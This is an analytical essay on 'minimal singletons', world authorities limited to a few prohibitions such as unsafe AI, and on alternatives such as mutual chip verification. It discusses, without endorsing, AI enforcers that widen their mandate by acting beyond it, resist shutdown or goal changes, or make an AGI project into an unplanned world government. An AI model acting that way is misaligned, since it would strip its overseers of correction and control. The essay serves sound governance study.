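# Minimal singletons: a single authority limited to a few prohibitions in a world with advanced AI

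## What a minimal singleton is

A minimal singleton is a single supreme authority over the whole world that uses its power only to enforce a short list of prohibitions. Proposals differ on the list, but it usually covers unsafe artificial intelligence, weapons of mass destruction and aggressive war. States, firms and individuals decide everything else, including taxes, schooling, religion and most technology. The authority could be a human institution, an AI system or a combination of the two. The idea appeals to people who fear that technology will make enormous destructive power widely available, a possibility the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called the vulnerable world hypothesis. These people also fear what a world government with general powers would become.

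Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Under his definition, the agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

By definition, a minimal singleton has the second power, so it could move borders or tax people for more than its own upkeep. The power is easy to overlook because a rule forbids the singleton from doing either.

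How far the domain extends depends on who is close enough to affect it. Many singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. But a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to challenge it.

### Forms a singleton could take

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. A friendly artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be another, provided that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also lists a human mind that is uploaded to a computer and then enhances itself until it dominates the world. His earlier essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) mentions a stable alliance of leading powers.

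The oddest item on the list is a moral code with no ruler. Suppose a code spreads that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, and can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, outsiders do better by joining, and the code may become universal. If it is also prescriptive enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across world society, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton.

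This is why the concept is much wider than world government, which needs offices and officials. In an Effective Altruism Forum entry on the term, the contributor Pablo writes that humanity only has to behave roughly like a coherent agent to count as a singleton. According to Bostrom, all varieties of singleton can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but anyone who held back alone would lose out.

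A moral code is probably the least promising form of minimal singleton. A code with three prohibitions may be too limited to coordinate a world society, in which case it fails Bostrom's condition. It also provides no one to decide whether a new kind of AI system falls under the ban. A workable proposal will almost certainly need an enforcer, a body or AI system that detects and stops violations. The enforcer and the singleton need not be the same. If a human assembly can reliably switch off an AI enforcer, the supreme agency is the assembly together with the machine it controls, and the machine alone is not a singleton.

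### The barely noticeable enforcer

Bostrom's concept of a singleton allows for one that governs very little. In the 2005 note he described a superintelligent machine that would be almost undetectable in the daily lives of the people under it. It would enforce the background conditions needed to guarantee security or to carry out a few other minimal tasks of government. Most people would presumably never encounter it unless they came close to doing something it prohibited.

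In the 2004 essay, Bostrom similarly says that a singleton could be "a rather minimalist structure" and need not prohibit novelty and experimentation. It could let an experiment run because it could still step in if the results turned malignant. *Singleton* (2020), an entry on the forum LessWrong by Alex_Altair, Zack_M_Davis and colleagues, likewise describes an authority that allows diverse forms of organisation within strict limits. Later proposals called "AI Nanny" and "night-watchman ASI" develop versions in which the authority is a machine. The second name alludes to the night-watchman state, which Robert Nozick defended as the minimal state and which is limited to protecting people against force, theft and fraud and to enforcing contracts.

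Bostrom also warned against assuming that a singleton must have the traits people associate with large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity, lack of imagination, inefficiency, a habit of micromanaging and a tendency to expand its own powers. Some possible singletons would have these traits, he wrote, but others might not.

This seems right as a claim about what is possible, since a machine need not want a larger budget or a longer career. But the warning only removes one reason to expect expansion, without giving any reason to expect restraint. Bostrom's note describes no mechanism that would limit a machine to its background conditions.

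However, Bostrom's definition also requires a singleton to be able to prevent threats to its supremacy. In the 2004 essay he concluded that, to be sure of lasting, it would have to regulate its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. A list that forbids unsafe AI, weapons of mass destruction and aggressive war therefore has an unwritten fourth item, a ban on challenging the enforcer. It is hard to say in advance how much of ordinary politics, research and commerce that ban would cover.

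### Power held and power permitted

*State-Building* (Fukuyama, 2004) distinguishes the scope of a state from its strength, which people often treat as one quantity when they call a government "strong" or "big". Fukuyama was writing about ordinary states, but the distinction carries over fairly well to a singleton. In a talk on the book, he drew scope and strength as the two axes of a chart. Scope is the set of functions a state takes on, ranging from defence, law and order and property rights to industrial policy and the allocation of credit. Strength is the state's ability to enforce its rules.

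A state can fall anywhere on this chart. Fukuyama put Sierra Leone close to the origin because it attempted little and did it badly, and put Turkey and Brazil among the states that attempted too much with weak administration. States can also move along the two axes separately. Russia after communism shed functions and lost strength at the same time, whereas New Zealand cut its government's functions in the 1980s and then administered the remaining ones better.

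Fukuyama's scope describes what a state does. For a singleton, the better measure is its mandate, or what it *may* do, because the worry is about the power it holds but is not supposed to use. A narrow mandate is a written list of the only things the enforcer may act on. Sorted by mandate, the main types are as follows.

| Arrangement | Power held | Mandate | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal singleton | Supreme | A short, closed list of prohibitions | A machine that enforces a few background conditions |
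| Benign but extensive singleton | Supreme | Broad, and used for the general good | A world republic that taxes and subsidises to steer how society develops |
| Tyrannical singleton | Supreme | Whatever its rulers choose | A global regime that imposes one creed |
| Ordinary international body | Weak | Usually narrow | An inspectorate that enters only where states consent |

The 2004 essay mentions minimalist structures but mostly concerns the benign but extensive type of singleton. Bostrom feared that competition among digital minds might eventually favour minds with no consciousness, or with no time for anything except work. His remedy was a large programme of social policy, in which a singleton would tax such minds, subsidise those capable of a good life and perhaps ban the creation of the most dangerous kinds.

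Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a tyrannical singleton, an intolerant world government that allows only a small part of the good things a future world could contain, perhaps because it was founded on mistaken religious or ethical convictions. A small group might set one up if it controlled the first superintelligence and could select its goals. The paper also describes a religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, permanently halts technological progress, and uses surveillance or mind control to prevent revolt. A short list of prohibitions is narrow only if each prohibition is narrow, and this movement's single ban on new technology would affect almost every part of life.

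The first three rows of the table have the same entry under power. An ordinary state that wants to run more of its citizens' lives usually has to build the means first, which takes time and draws attention. A minimal singleton already has the means, by definition. It would move down the table if its mandate changed or its enforcer stopped respecting the existing one. The proposal therefore depends almost entirely on whether an authority with very great power can remain limited to a very small mandate for long.

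Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examined a similar combination, in which an AI system far more capable than any human institution is constitutionally limited to a domain such as monitoring existential risks or verifying compliance with treaties. Human institutions could suspend or dissolve the system and would have to reauthorise it periodically. Rost doubts that the limits would hold, and part of the argument applies even if they do. It draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which a person is unfree if someone has the uncontrolled capacity to interfere arbitrarily with them, even if that capacity is never used. On this view, a benevolent enforcer that never strays from its list still dominates the people under it unless they can effectively contest what it does.

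Someone who defines freedom as the absence of actual interference will be much less troubled. Evidence about how enforcers behave could not settle this disagreement, because the two sides hold an authority to different standards.

The rest of Rost's case is about behaviour and describes three ways a bounded mandate might widen. Legislatures that see the system perform well may give it more tasks, each by a proper vote and without misconduct by anyone. In a crisis, the system may act beyond its mandate and win approval afterwards because the intervention worked. And since real problems do not divide neatly into domains, a system that can see how they depend on each other has a constant reason to act outside its mandate "in the name of coordination". Rost assumes that the system at least tries to fulfil its mandate, so the argument does not require a hostile machine. The analysis is conceptual,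 without experiments, and Rost thinks that better institutional design, such as independent review of the mandate's boundaries, might solve the problem of scope.

### What a singleton could solve and what it would endanger

Bostrom gave four coordination problems that a good singleton might solve and that a world of many independent powers might not:

- arms races, which are costly even when they do not end in war;
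- a race to colonise space that would burn up resources no one yet owns;
- extreme inequality, where one state or group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or to seize vast resources;
- evolutionary pressures that lead somewhere terrible.

The 2004 essay explains why a local authority cannot serve the same purpose. A power that restrains itself for the sake of its values becomes less productive than unrestrained rivals, which outcompete it over time. It may even drop its restraint early because it expects to lose. A singleton can keep its restraint because it has no rivals to outcompete it.

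A *minimal* singleton would bring only some of these benefits. Bans on certain weapons, on unsafe AI and on aggressive war address arms races directly. They would also block the most violent version of the third problem, but not a gradual, peaceful concentration of wealth. The colonisation race calls for some allocation of territory, and Bostrom proposed solving the evolutionary problem by changing what leads to reproductive success across a whole population. Neither measure fits on a short list of prohibitions, so an advocate of minimal singletons has to accept those losses or lengthen the list.

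Bostrom's chief worry was that the singleton would turn out bad. When a state turns bad, only part of civilisation suffers, and several things limit the damage. A stagnating state may fall behind its competitors, its people may emigrate, and other states may intervene. Foreign inventions also reach it, and more successful societies serve as a model for reform. A bad singleton would have none of these checks, because there would be no societies outside it. Bostrom's other concerns were the extra layer of bureaucracy and the danger of trying to create a singleton by force while other powers can still resist, although he noted that trying to prevent one can be dangerous too.

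The minimal version compares well here. On every matter outside the list, states would still compete, copy one another and take in one another's emigrants. This is roughly the internal variety that Bostrom suggested a good singleton might deliberately maintain. But no one could escape the listed prohibitions by emigrating, and if the enforcer exceeded its mandate, emigrating would offer no escape on other matters either.

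### Whether a singleton would form and last

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he judged it "more likely true than not". His main historical evidence is that social organisation has long been growing in scale, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and regional alliances. He also expected technologies such as surveillance, reliable lie detection and AI to help a singleton form, though cryptography might hinder singletons that rely on central control. A catastrophe could speed up the process, as two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. A singleton with good enough security technology might be stable forever.

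The historical trend is fairly weak evidence because every step in it took place among rivals, and the last step, to a singleton, would leave none. The hypothesis also covers singletons of any kind, so someone could accept it and still think a minimal one very unlikely.

Palladium's *god hates singletons* (2023) makes a much stronger claim about rivals. It argues that minds and polities hold together only while they pursue narrow aims against outside resistance. Without that resistance, it says, the military branches, agencies, industries and cities inside a singleton start competing for sovereignty, until the singleton loses both its unity and its values. The essay also appeals to Gödel's and Löb's theorems, and to the failure of a twenty-year research effort at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to design agents with provably stable values. The theorems limit what a consistent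 formal system can prove about itself, which is far from showing that any world authority must break up. The political argument is more plausible. An enforcer with a small mandate has fewer departments that could compete with one another, but a faction would gain just as much by taking control of it.

Palladium also objects that rapid technological change undermines the assumptions about the world that a rule rests on, so that the rule's terms stop being clear. "Unsafe AI" is an obvious candidate for such a term. The objection applies to a short list of prohibitions as much as to a long one.

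Judging a proposal for a minimal singleton therefore involves three questions. The first is whether the mandate can be precise enough for an enforcer and its overseers to tell a violation from everything else. The second is whether the mandate can stay narrow in use. It might widen through mission creep, in which an institution's activities grow beyond its founding mandate by formal change or reinterpretation, or through capture, in which a faction gains control of the authority and uses it for its own ends. The third is whether anyone could stop the authority's expansion before lock-in, the point at which reversal becomes practically impossible. If the enforcer is an AI, the answer to the third question depends largely on corrigibility, meaning whether the system would accept correction, retraining and shutdown by its legitimate overseers when it has the power to refuse.

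## Deciding whether a single enforcer is needed

A supreme authority is hard to control and perhaps impossible to remove, so anyone who proposes one has to show that nothing weaker would work. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that ordinary states and treaties may not be enough. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than careful policy.

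He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade.

The semi-anarchic condition has three features. First, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns. Second, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems when vital national interests are at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely from self-interest, while a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis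 is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

### Four types of vulnerability

In Bostrom's main example, "easy nukes", anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. He calls this a *Type-1* vulnerability, meaning a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A technology that is harder to use can still be a Type-1 vulnerability if it is more destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if the same effort produced a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release, civilisation probably would not last more than a few years.

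Punishment cannot solve this problem, because some people would act even if they knew the police would catch them. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this. He suggests that halving their number would reduce the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent. No one knows how many willing destroyers it would take to bring down civilisation with a new technology, and Bostrom spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the group shrinks it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude (the base-10 logarithm of 2). If his uncertainty spans three to six orders, that is 5 to 10 per cent of the range.

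His proposed remedy is preventive policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a monitored camera. If some states refuse to police their citizens this closely, global governance has to compel them.

In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause devastation. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". If navies could easily track missile submarines and no one could detect a launch in time, whichever nuclear power struck first would survive fairly well, so each would have reason to strike out of fear of the other. Closer policing of citizens does not solve this, and Bostrom thinks it might make such conflicts worse. The remedy is global governance, either through disarmament with intrusive inspections or through a world institution that keeps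 its own arsenal in case anyone rearms. He places a race to build superintelligence here too, since the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

A *Type-2b* vulnerability arises when a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage that adds up to devastation. In the "worse global warming" scenario, the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is in reality, and the world warms by 15 or 20°C. Global governance is again the remedy, because some states would otherwise leave the costly work to others. It would not usually require close surveillance, because emissions build up slowly. Authorities can penalise polluters afterwards, and it matters little if a few escape.

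Finally, a *Type-0* vulnerability is a hidden danger that causes devastation by accident. In Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" scenario, a physics experiment turns the Earth into strange matter, although the safety analysis had looked reassuring. Scientists made a similar error before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954. They predicted a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom excludes accidents caused by rivals racing, so in a Type-0 case even well-coordinated actors would go ahead, and a singleton could make the same mistake. His only remedy is more caution and risk assessment. He considers this weak, and it fails if less cautious actors soon get the same technology.

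### What the argument supports

Bostrom concludes that these dangers give a *pro tanto* reason (one that other reasons may outweigh) to strengthen surveillance, policing and global governance. The strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He also lists serious dangers of such measures, including despotism and the capture of a world government, and gives no overall verdict.

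The capacities he has in mind are narrow, and together they come close to a minimal singleton. The police would need to suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. The global institution would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate potential black-ball technologies and manage the very worst commons problems. It would not have to make states cooperate on anything else, and under the hypothesis it would not have to be legitimate. A superpower that could impose its own scheme on everyone in an emergency would be enough. A designer who wants the world's consent has to justify that requirement on other grounds.

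Bostrom doubts that waiting until a specific danger appears would work, because both superpowers acknowledged the danger of nuclear war throughout the Cold War and still achieved only limited disarmament. If someone published an easy method of mass destruction online, the world might have only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building the capacity for surveillance and interception early and leaving most of it unused, though he admits that this would also make oppression easier.

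He also suggests much smaller measures for the most worrying fields. For example, a few closely monitored providers could supply synthetic DNA, so laboratories would not need their own synthesis machines. Such measures cover only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while, but where they are enough, a world authority would be excessive.

### Objections to the remedy

A common objection is that a state with the power to reduce catastrophic risks might not use it for that. Governments could already end many subsidies that harm the environment, but they keep them because well-organised groups benefit. A global surveillance state could also add to the risks that justified it, because it would have reasons to develop advanced weapons and AI to stay in control, and to treat dissent as a threat to its mission.

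The usual reply is that Bostrom describes what general protection would require, without promising that a government would use the capacity well. That is a fair defence of his paper, but anyone who wants to build the enforcer would still need reasons to expect it to act on the prohibitions and on little else. Bostrom only sketches such safeguards, suggesting that several independent parties must give permission before the surveillance system can operate.

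Another objection is that protective technology could make a single enforcer unnecessary. Cheap vaccines and good protective equipment might defeat an engineered pandemic without anyone watching every laboratory. Some critics go further and argue for faster and broader research, since making many discoveries at once makes it more likely that a remedy is found no later than the danger.

A defence does nothing until people deploy it. An attacker may need to release a pathogen only once, whereas a vaccine has to reach billions of people, so the vaccine could come too late even if researchers discovered both on the same day. If existing defences would stop the attacks, the technology would not be a Type-1 vulnerability under Bostrom's definition. These points refute the claim that progress alone makes the world safe, but they do not show that defences always fail. For each danger, a designer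 should ask how long a defence would take to spread, because one that spreads fast enough removes the need for a prohibition.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but is reluctant to accept Bostrom's remedy. He places Bostrom's hypothesis at one end of a continuum. At the other end is a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that capabilities that make ruin near-inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. Neither hypothesis can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology anyone might ever develop. People's views on them depend heavily on intuitions from their own fields.

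Some facts can still make a vulnerable world more or less plausible. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so nuclear weapons are expensive for reasons other than the price of energy. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Fire would be almost unknown there and would seem impossible until someone understood enough chemistry to start one. It could then spread across the sands. He has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it. He adds that danger depends on surroundings as well as physics, since fire does less harm where people have fire-resistant materials and firefighting institutions, which gives some support to the case for protective technology.

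Nielsen suspects there are solutions other than Bostrom's but does not discuss them. Instead he asks, without offering a design, whether "provably beneficial surveillance" is possible, meaning surveillance with very strong guarantees that it would suppress catastrophic risks and leave people at least as free as they are now. He thinks surveillance is more naturally a monopoly than computation is, which favours a single watcher. However, he finds it encouraging that most existing systems have little outside oversight and rarely divide the work among bodies with different motives, because this leaves obvious improvements to try.

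### Mutual verification without a world regulator

For AI, the most developed alternative to a single enforcer is probably Plan A, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *AI 2040* recommends the plan but does not predict that it will happen. In its scenario, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 through what Axios' *First look* (2026) reported as a "verified slowdown".

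Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some text to the plan, explains how two governments that distrust each other could do this:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or manufacture.
2. They locate existing chips, most of which sit in enormous data centres, and trace the rest through sales records.
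3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that both sides can audit.

The group estimates that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Companies would keep training AI systems in the licensed centres, under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same rate.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a plan he co-wrote. Each country would regulate its own companies, without a global regulator, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. Companies in several countries would reach similar capabilities, so that no project gained an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newest computers by using kill switches or attacking data centres in third countries. The initial verification hardware would cost billions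 of dollars, but less than ten billion.

The plan has limited time to work. Alexander notes that the New START arms treaty expired in 2026 and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Hidden chips also limit the time available. The group calculates that a country using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors. But *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up by the plan's authors, reports "substantial uncertainty" about covert projects.

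More efficient algorithms may be the most serious problem. Alexander concedes that once someone can train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, deals between states that distrust each other become impossible, because either side could hide the few machines needed. A critic replying to the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to find and publish such an algorithm, and wants criminal penalties for spreading it. Another participant pointed out that if the US and Chinese governments both had the algorithm, each could run it in secret. Plan A includes measures to slow algorithmic progress, so the dispute is about whether they would be strong enough.

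A halt would provide more time than a slowdown. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop dangerous AI advances until development can proceed safely, while people keep access to current, safe applications. A halt would also rely on verification, which works better for some activities than others. Harack (*Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025) expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. A system that can count chips in data centres may therefore be little help in checking what the software in a military drone does.

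Plan A ends with people giving their AI systems final control over matters such as nuclear weapons, around 2040, once they are very confident that the systems are aligned. Human governments keep making ordinary policy, but an AI would refuse if a leader tried to launch missiles without reason. If the AI systems acted together and no one could overrule them, they would come close to a minimal singleton. Mutual verification would then have postponed the decision about a single enforcer and given people more time to make it safely.

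### Sabotage and several enforcers

Deterrence by threatened sabotage does not require an agreement. Each major power watches its rivals' AI projects and threatens to use cyberattacks or strikes on data centres to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. Supporters call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

The threat of sabotage works only if rivals can find the project, damage it, and roughly agree on what would provoke them. It also gives governments a reason to hide their data centres, and a mistaken attack could start a war. Plan A's kill switches are a negotiated form of the same threat, and probably a safer one because both sides know the targets in advance. But sabotage offers little protection against a small group with a pathogen, because the group has no large facility to attack and may not care about retaliation.

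Another option is for several sovereign enforcers to apply the same prohibitions, each in its own territory, and check one another. This avoids a single point of failure, but for some dangers one enforcer's failure could endanger everyone. If each of 190 states independently had a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt in its territory in a given year, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 15 per cent (0.99 to the power of 190). With five states it would be about 95 per cent. Real failures are not independent, and a single enforcer would make mistakes too, but no state could opt out of its enforcement.

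Several enforcers are therefore most promising where only a few states can cause the harm. They would still have to settle disputes among themselves. A commenter on *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* doubts that democracies other than the United States would have any real say in Plan A's governing consortium, because China would object to a body that could outvote it. If the enforcers could reliably act together against any challenger, including one of their own, they would form a singleton under Bostrom's definition.

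### A world government that no one planned

All these comparisons assume that people will choose between arrangements. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) might become a world government without anyone deciding to create one.

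If a project can align the AGI it builds, it has to decide whose instructions or principles the AGI follows, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the final say. A large enough intelligence explosion would then turn the AGI into ASI, and the project might become powerful enough to disarm every military and stop anyone else from building ASI. Others would then regain power only if the project chose to hand it back.

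Forethought considers this possible but not certain. It depends on how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it continues and how little the project relies on outsiders. A private company is the least likely to reach this position, because its government can monitor it and take it over. Other countries might check a government project by threatening war or withholding components for making chips to get access to the AI model. A coalition of governments that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to check in this way.

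Forethought nevertheless thinks the possibility strengthens the case for a coalition, because the other members could oppose any member that became authoritarian. It favours a coalition of democratic countries under an interim agreement, partly because it doubts that the United States would give up enough power for global democracy. Each country's voting weight would be fixed so that none could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would need major benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, or they might steal the model or attack the project. Forethought holds these views weakly and does not claim that they settle what is best overall.

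The scenario weakens the case for declining to build a singleton. If nobody deliberately builds a minimal one, a fast and concentrated intelligence explosion may produce a singleton by accident, with no limits on its mandate. But Plan A is meant to prevent that concentration, so the scenario also supports mutual verification while it is still possible.

### Matching the arrangement to the danger

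The table's final column is a judgement about the least powerful arrangement likely to work, assuming no adequate defence has already spread. A danger can move between rows. For example, if algorithms became efficient enough, AI that only a few companies can train today would move to the row for ordinary hardware, and an arrangement that suited the old row would then fail.

| Type of danger | Actors able to cause it | Does deterrence work? | Weakest arrangement that would suffice |
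|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen accident (Type-0) | Whoever first uses the technology | No, because no one intends harm | None reliably; independent risk review before use helps, and a single enforcer could make the same mistake |
| Mass destruction with common materials (Type-1) | Potentially millions of people | No, because some people accept any penalty | Preventive policing everywhere, with a global authority that can compel states to take part |
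| Mass destruction that still requires scarce equipment | Specialised laboratories and organised groups | Partly | National licensing and controls on suppliers, under common standards |
| First strike with decisive weapons (Type-2a) | A few states | Only while each side can retaliate | Verified disarmament if inspectors can expose cheating in time; otherwise a global authority with its own force |
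| Dangerous AI that requires large data centres (Type-2a) | A few states and companies | Partly, while rivals can find and disable the sites | Mutual verification, with each state regulating its own companies |
| Dangerous AI that runs on ordinary hardware (Type-1) | Very many people | No | The same policing and global authority as for mass destruction with common materials |
| Slow harm from many small acts (Type-2b) | Billions of people and most states | Usually, through penalties after the fact | A global body that can enforce limits on states, without close surveillance of individuals |

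## Choosing what the enforcer may forbid

When a danger calls for a world authority, someone has to write down what that authority may forbid. Four published proposals for controlling advanced AI each start with a purpose that fits in a sentence, then add duties beyond it. Most of these additions are hard to keep out because there are sensible reasons for them.

### Four published mandates

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, Goertzel (2011) proposed a machine that would protect people from their own technology while they worked out how to create a much greater intelligence safely. The Nanny would be more intelligent than humans by roughly as much as humans are more intelligent than apes, and it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control a huge number of robots. Most of its proposed goals restrain the machine itself. It would resist changing its goals or rapidly changing its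 own intelligence, and it would avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals, and it would hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Two of the Nanny's goals affect everyone else more directly. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of things like food, water, housing and computers, and it would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals.

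The Nanny is not minimal, because it is a welfare programme with one prohibition attached. Its goal of helping to end involuntary death gives it a reason to regulate road traffic. Deleting the welfare goal would not produce a minimal singleton either, because the list never names weapons, war or unsafe AI. The Nanny would stop an engineered plague because plagues cause disease and death. Without the welfare goal, the prohibition would protect little more than the machine's own settings and the eventual handover. A designer who wanted a minimal version would have to name those dangers explicitly.

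Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (July 2025) begins with a much narrower purpose, which is to maintain world peace. Neyman, who works on AI alignment, imagines the system as the possible centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China, in a world where researchers have learned to align AI. It would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, and leave individual murders to national police. The proposal then gives it five more duties:

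- prevent others from training rival ASIs, or audit those systems to make sure they will not do anything it would want to stop;
- prevent anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance;
- stop countries from claiming large parts of space too early;
- prevent other kinds of lock-in, such as entrenched authoritarian rule enforced by AI;
- prevent underhanded negotiation, such as extortion.

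Neyman justifies the duty about space by imagining a treaty of 1700 in which England gave each of the other major powers part of Canada in return for all of the Milky Way outside the Earth. People today would reject the treaty because the powers of 1700 could not speak for later generations and did not understand what they were giving up.

A commenter on the proposal adds that war is the last resort in disputes between states, so banning it changes what each side can expect if talks fail. On Earth, present property rights could serve as the new fallback. Space has hardly any existing holdings, so a ban on war may also need a rule about who can claim what there.

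Another commenter thinks the clause is unnecessary because later powers would ignore such a claim, as most of the world ignored the treaty in which Spain and Portugal divided up newly discovered lands. The commenter also calls the ban on underhanded negotiation ambiguous, because most negotiation uses leverage of some kind. The second objection seems right, since an enforcer that judged which threats governments may make to one another would be involved in nearly all diplomacy.

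In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin starts with a ban on superintelligence, assuming that no one can make it safe. The enforcer would be "AI police", a global surveillance system that runs on narrow AI, which lacks general intelligence but performs particular tasks very well. In Turchin's step-by-step plan, the police also control biological risks and nuclear weapons. Soon afterwards, the side that has used its AI to dominate the world is supposed to take care of "all global problems, including climate change". Turchin warns that the plan could be dangerous and immoral, and does not recommend it.

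*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes a simpler version in which a surveillance system with little intelligence enforces only a ban on self-improving AI. But the paper's AI police would control self-improving AI "and other dangerous entities", a phrase that could cover almost anything.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a single international institution with the sole right to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested limit was 10^24 operations, and states would require cloud providers to enforce it. The states would keep the power to enforce the ban, so MAGIC would not be a singleton, but its mandate grows in much the same way.

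To last, the ban would need controls on the supply of AI chips, including export controls against states that refuse to join or fail to comply. The limit would also have to fall as algorithms became more efficient, and each reduction would bring more people under the ban with little change to its wording. MAGIC would do its own research, starting with narrow scientific systems that might help to cure cancer. If its systems proved safe enough, it would later move on to general-purpose AI. Members would share the benefits, and because this is partly an incentive to join, the founders could not easily drop the sharing.

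Bargaining can also narrow the list of prohibitions. Neyman accepts, with regret, that China might insist on an exemption for Taiwan. The enforcer would then protect some places from invasion and not others, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous an invasion would be.

A designer can separate clauses that name a harm from clauses that make the ban workable or the treaty attractive. Controls on chips, for example, should end when the ban no longer depends on them. If they are listed with the harms, the enforcer may keep treating them as ends in themselves.

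### Minimalists and maximalists

The world federalists of the 1940s had a similar dispute. They wanted to turn the new United Nations into a federation that could abolish war. In February 1947 five American groups merged under the full name "United World Federalists For World Government With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War" (Yoder, *The United World Federalists*). The limited aim was popular for a while. In a 1948 referendum, Connecticut voters endorsed the group's position by 130,548 to 11,467. A 1949 resolution before the House of Representatives, with 111 sponsors, called for a world federation with "definite and limited powers adequate to preserve peace" (quoted in *A History of Global Governance*, 2020).

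Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer, was the leading minimalist in this disagreement, according to Baratta's history of the movement, *The Politics of World Federation*. He argued that nations would accept only a minimal transfer of power at first, and that amendments could add more as the federation proved trustworthy. In *A Plan for Peace* (1950), he proposed a universal government with limited powers, followed by total disarmament. In 1958, Clark and the Harvard lawyer Louis Sohn published a detailed plan to abolish war by amending the United Nations Charter. According to Baratta's *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, their plan also made later amendments easier so that the organisation's powers could grow.

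The maximalists included Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, a professor of literature, and the other members of a University of Chicago committee. They argued that a world government with power only over security would be a police state, and that it could not bring lasting peace because injustice was at the root of the crisis. The preamble to *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948) states that "peace and justice stand or fall together". The federation they proposed would have regulated world trade and migration, levied taxes, issued money, planned economic development and supervised changes to borders.

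Both arguments apply to a minimal singleton. An enforcer that stops all wars between states also protects unjust borders, because no one can change them by force any more. That supports the maximalists. But governments that disagree about justice may still agree that they do not want to be bombed. Clark and Sohn kept the federation's powers small partly so that communist and authoritarian states could join. Clarence Streit, who wanted to begin with the Atlantic democracies alone, favoured much wider powers for that smaller union. A singleton has to cover everyone, so unless someone imposes it by force, it will probably need the shorter list of prohibitions.

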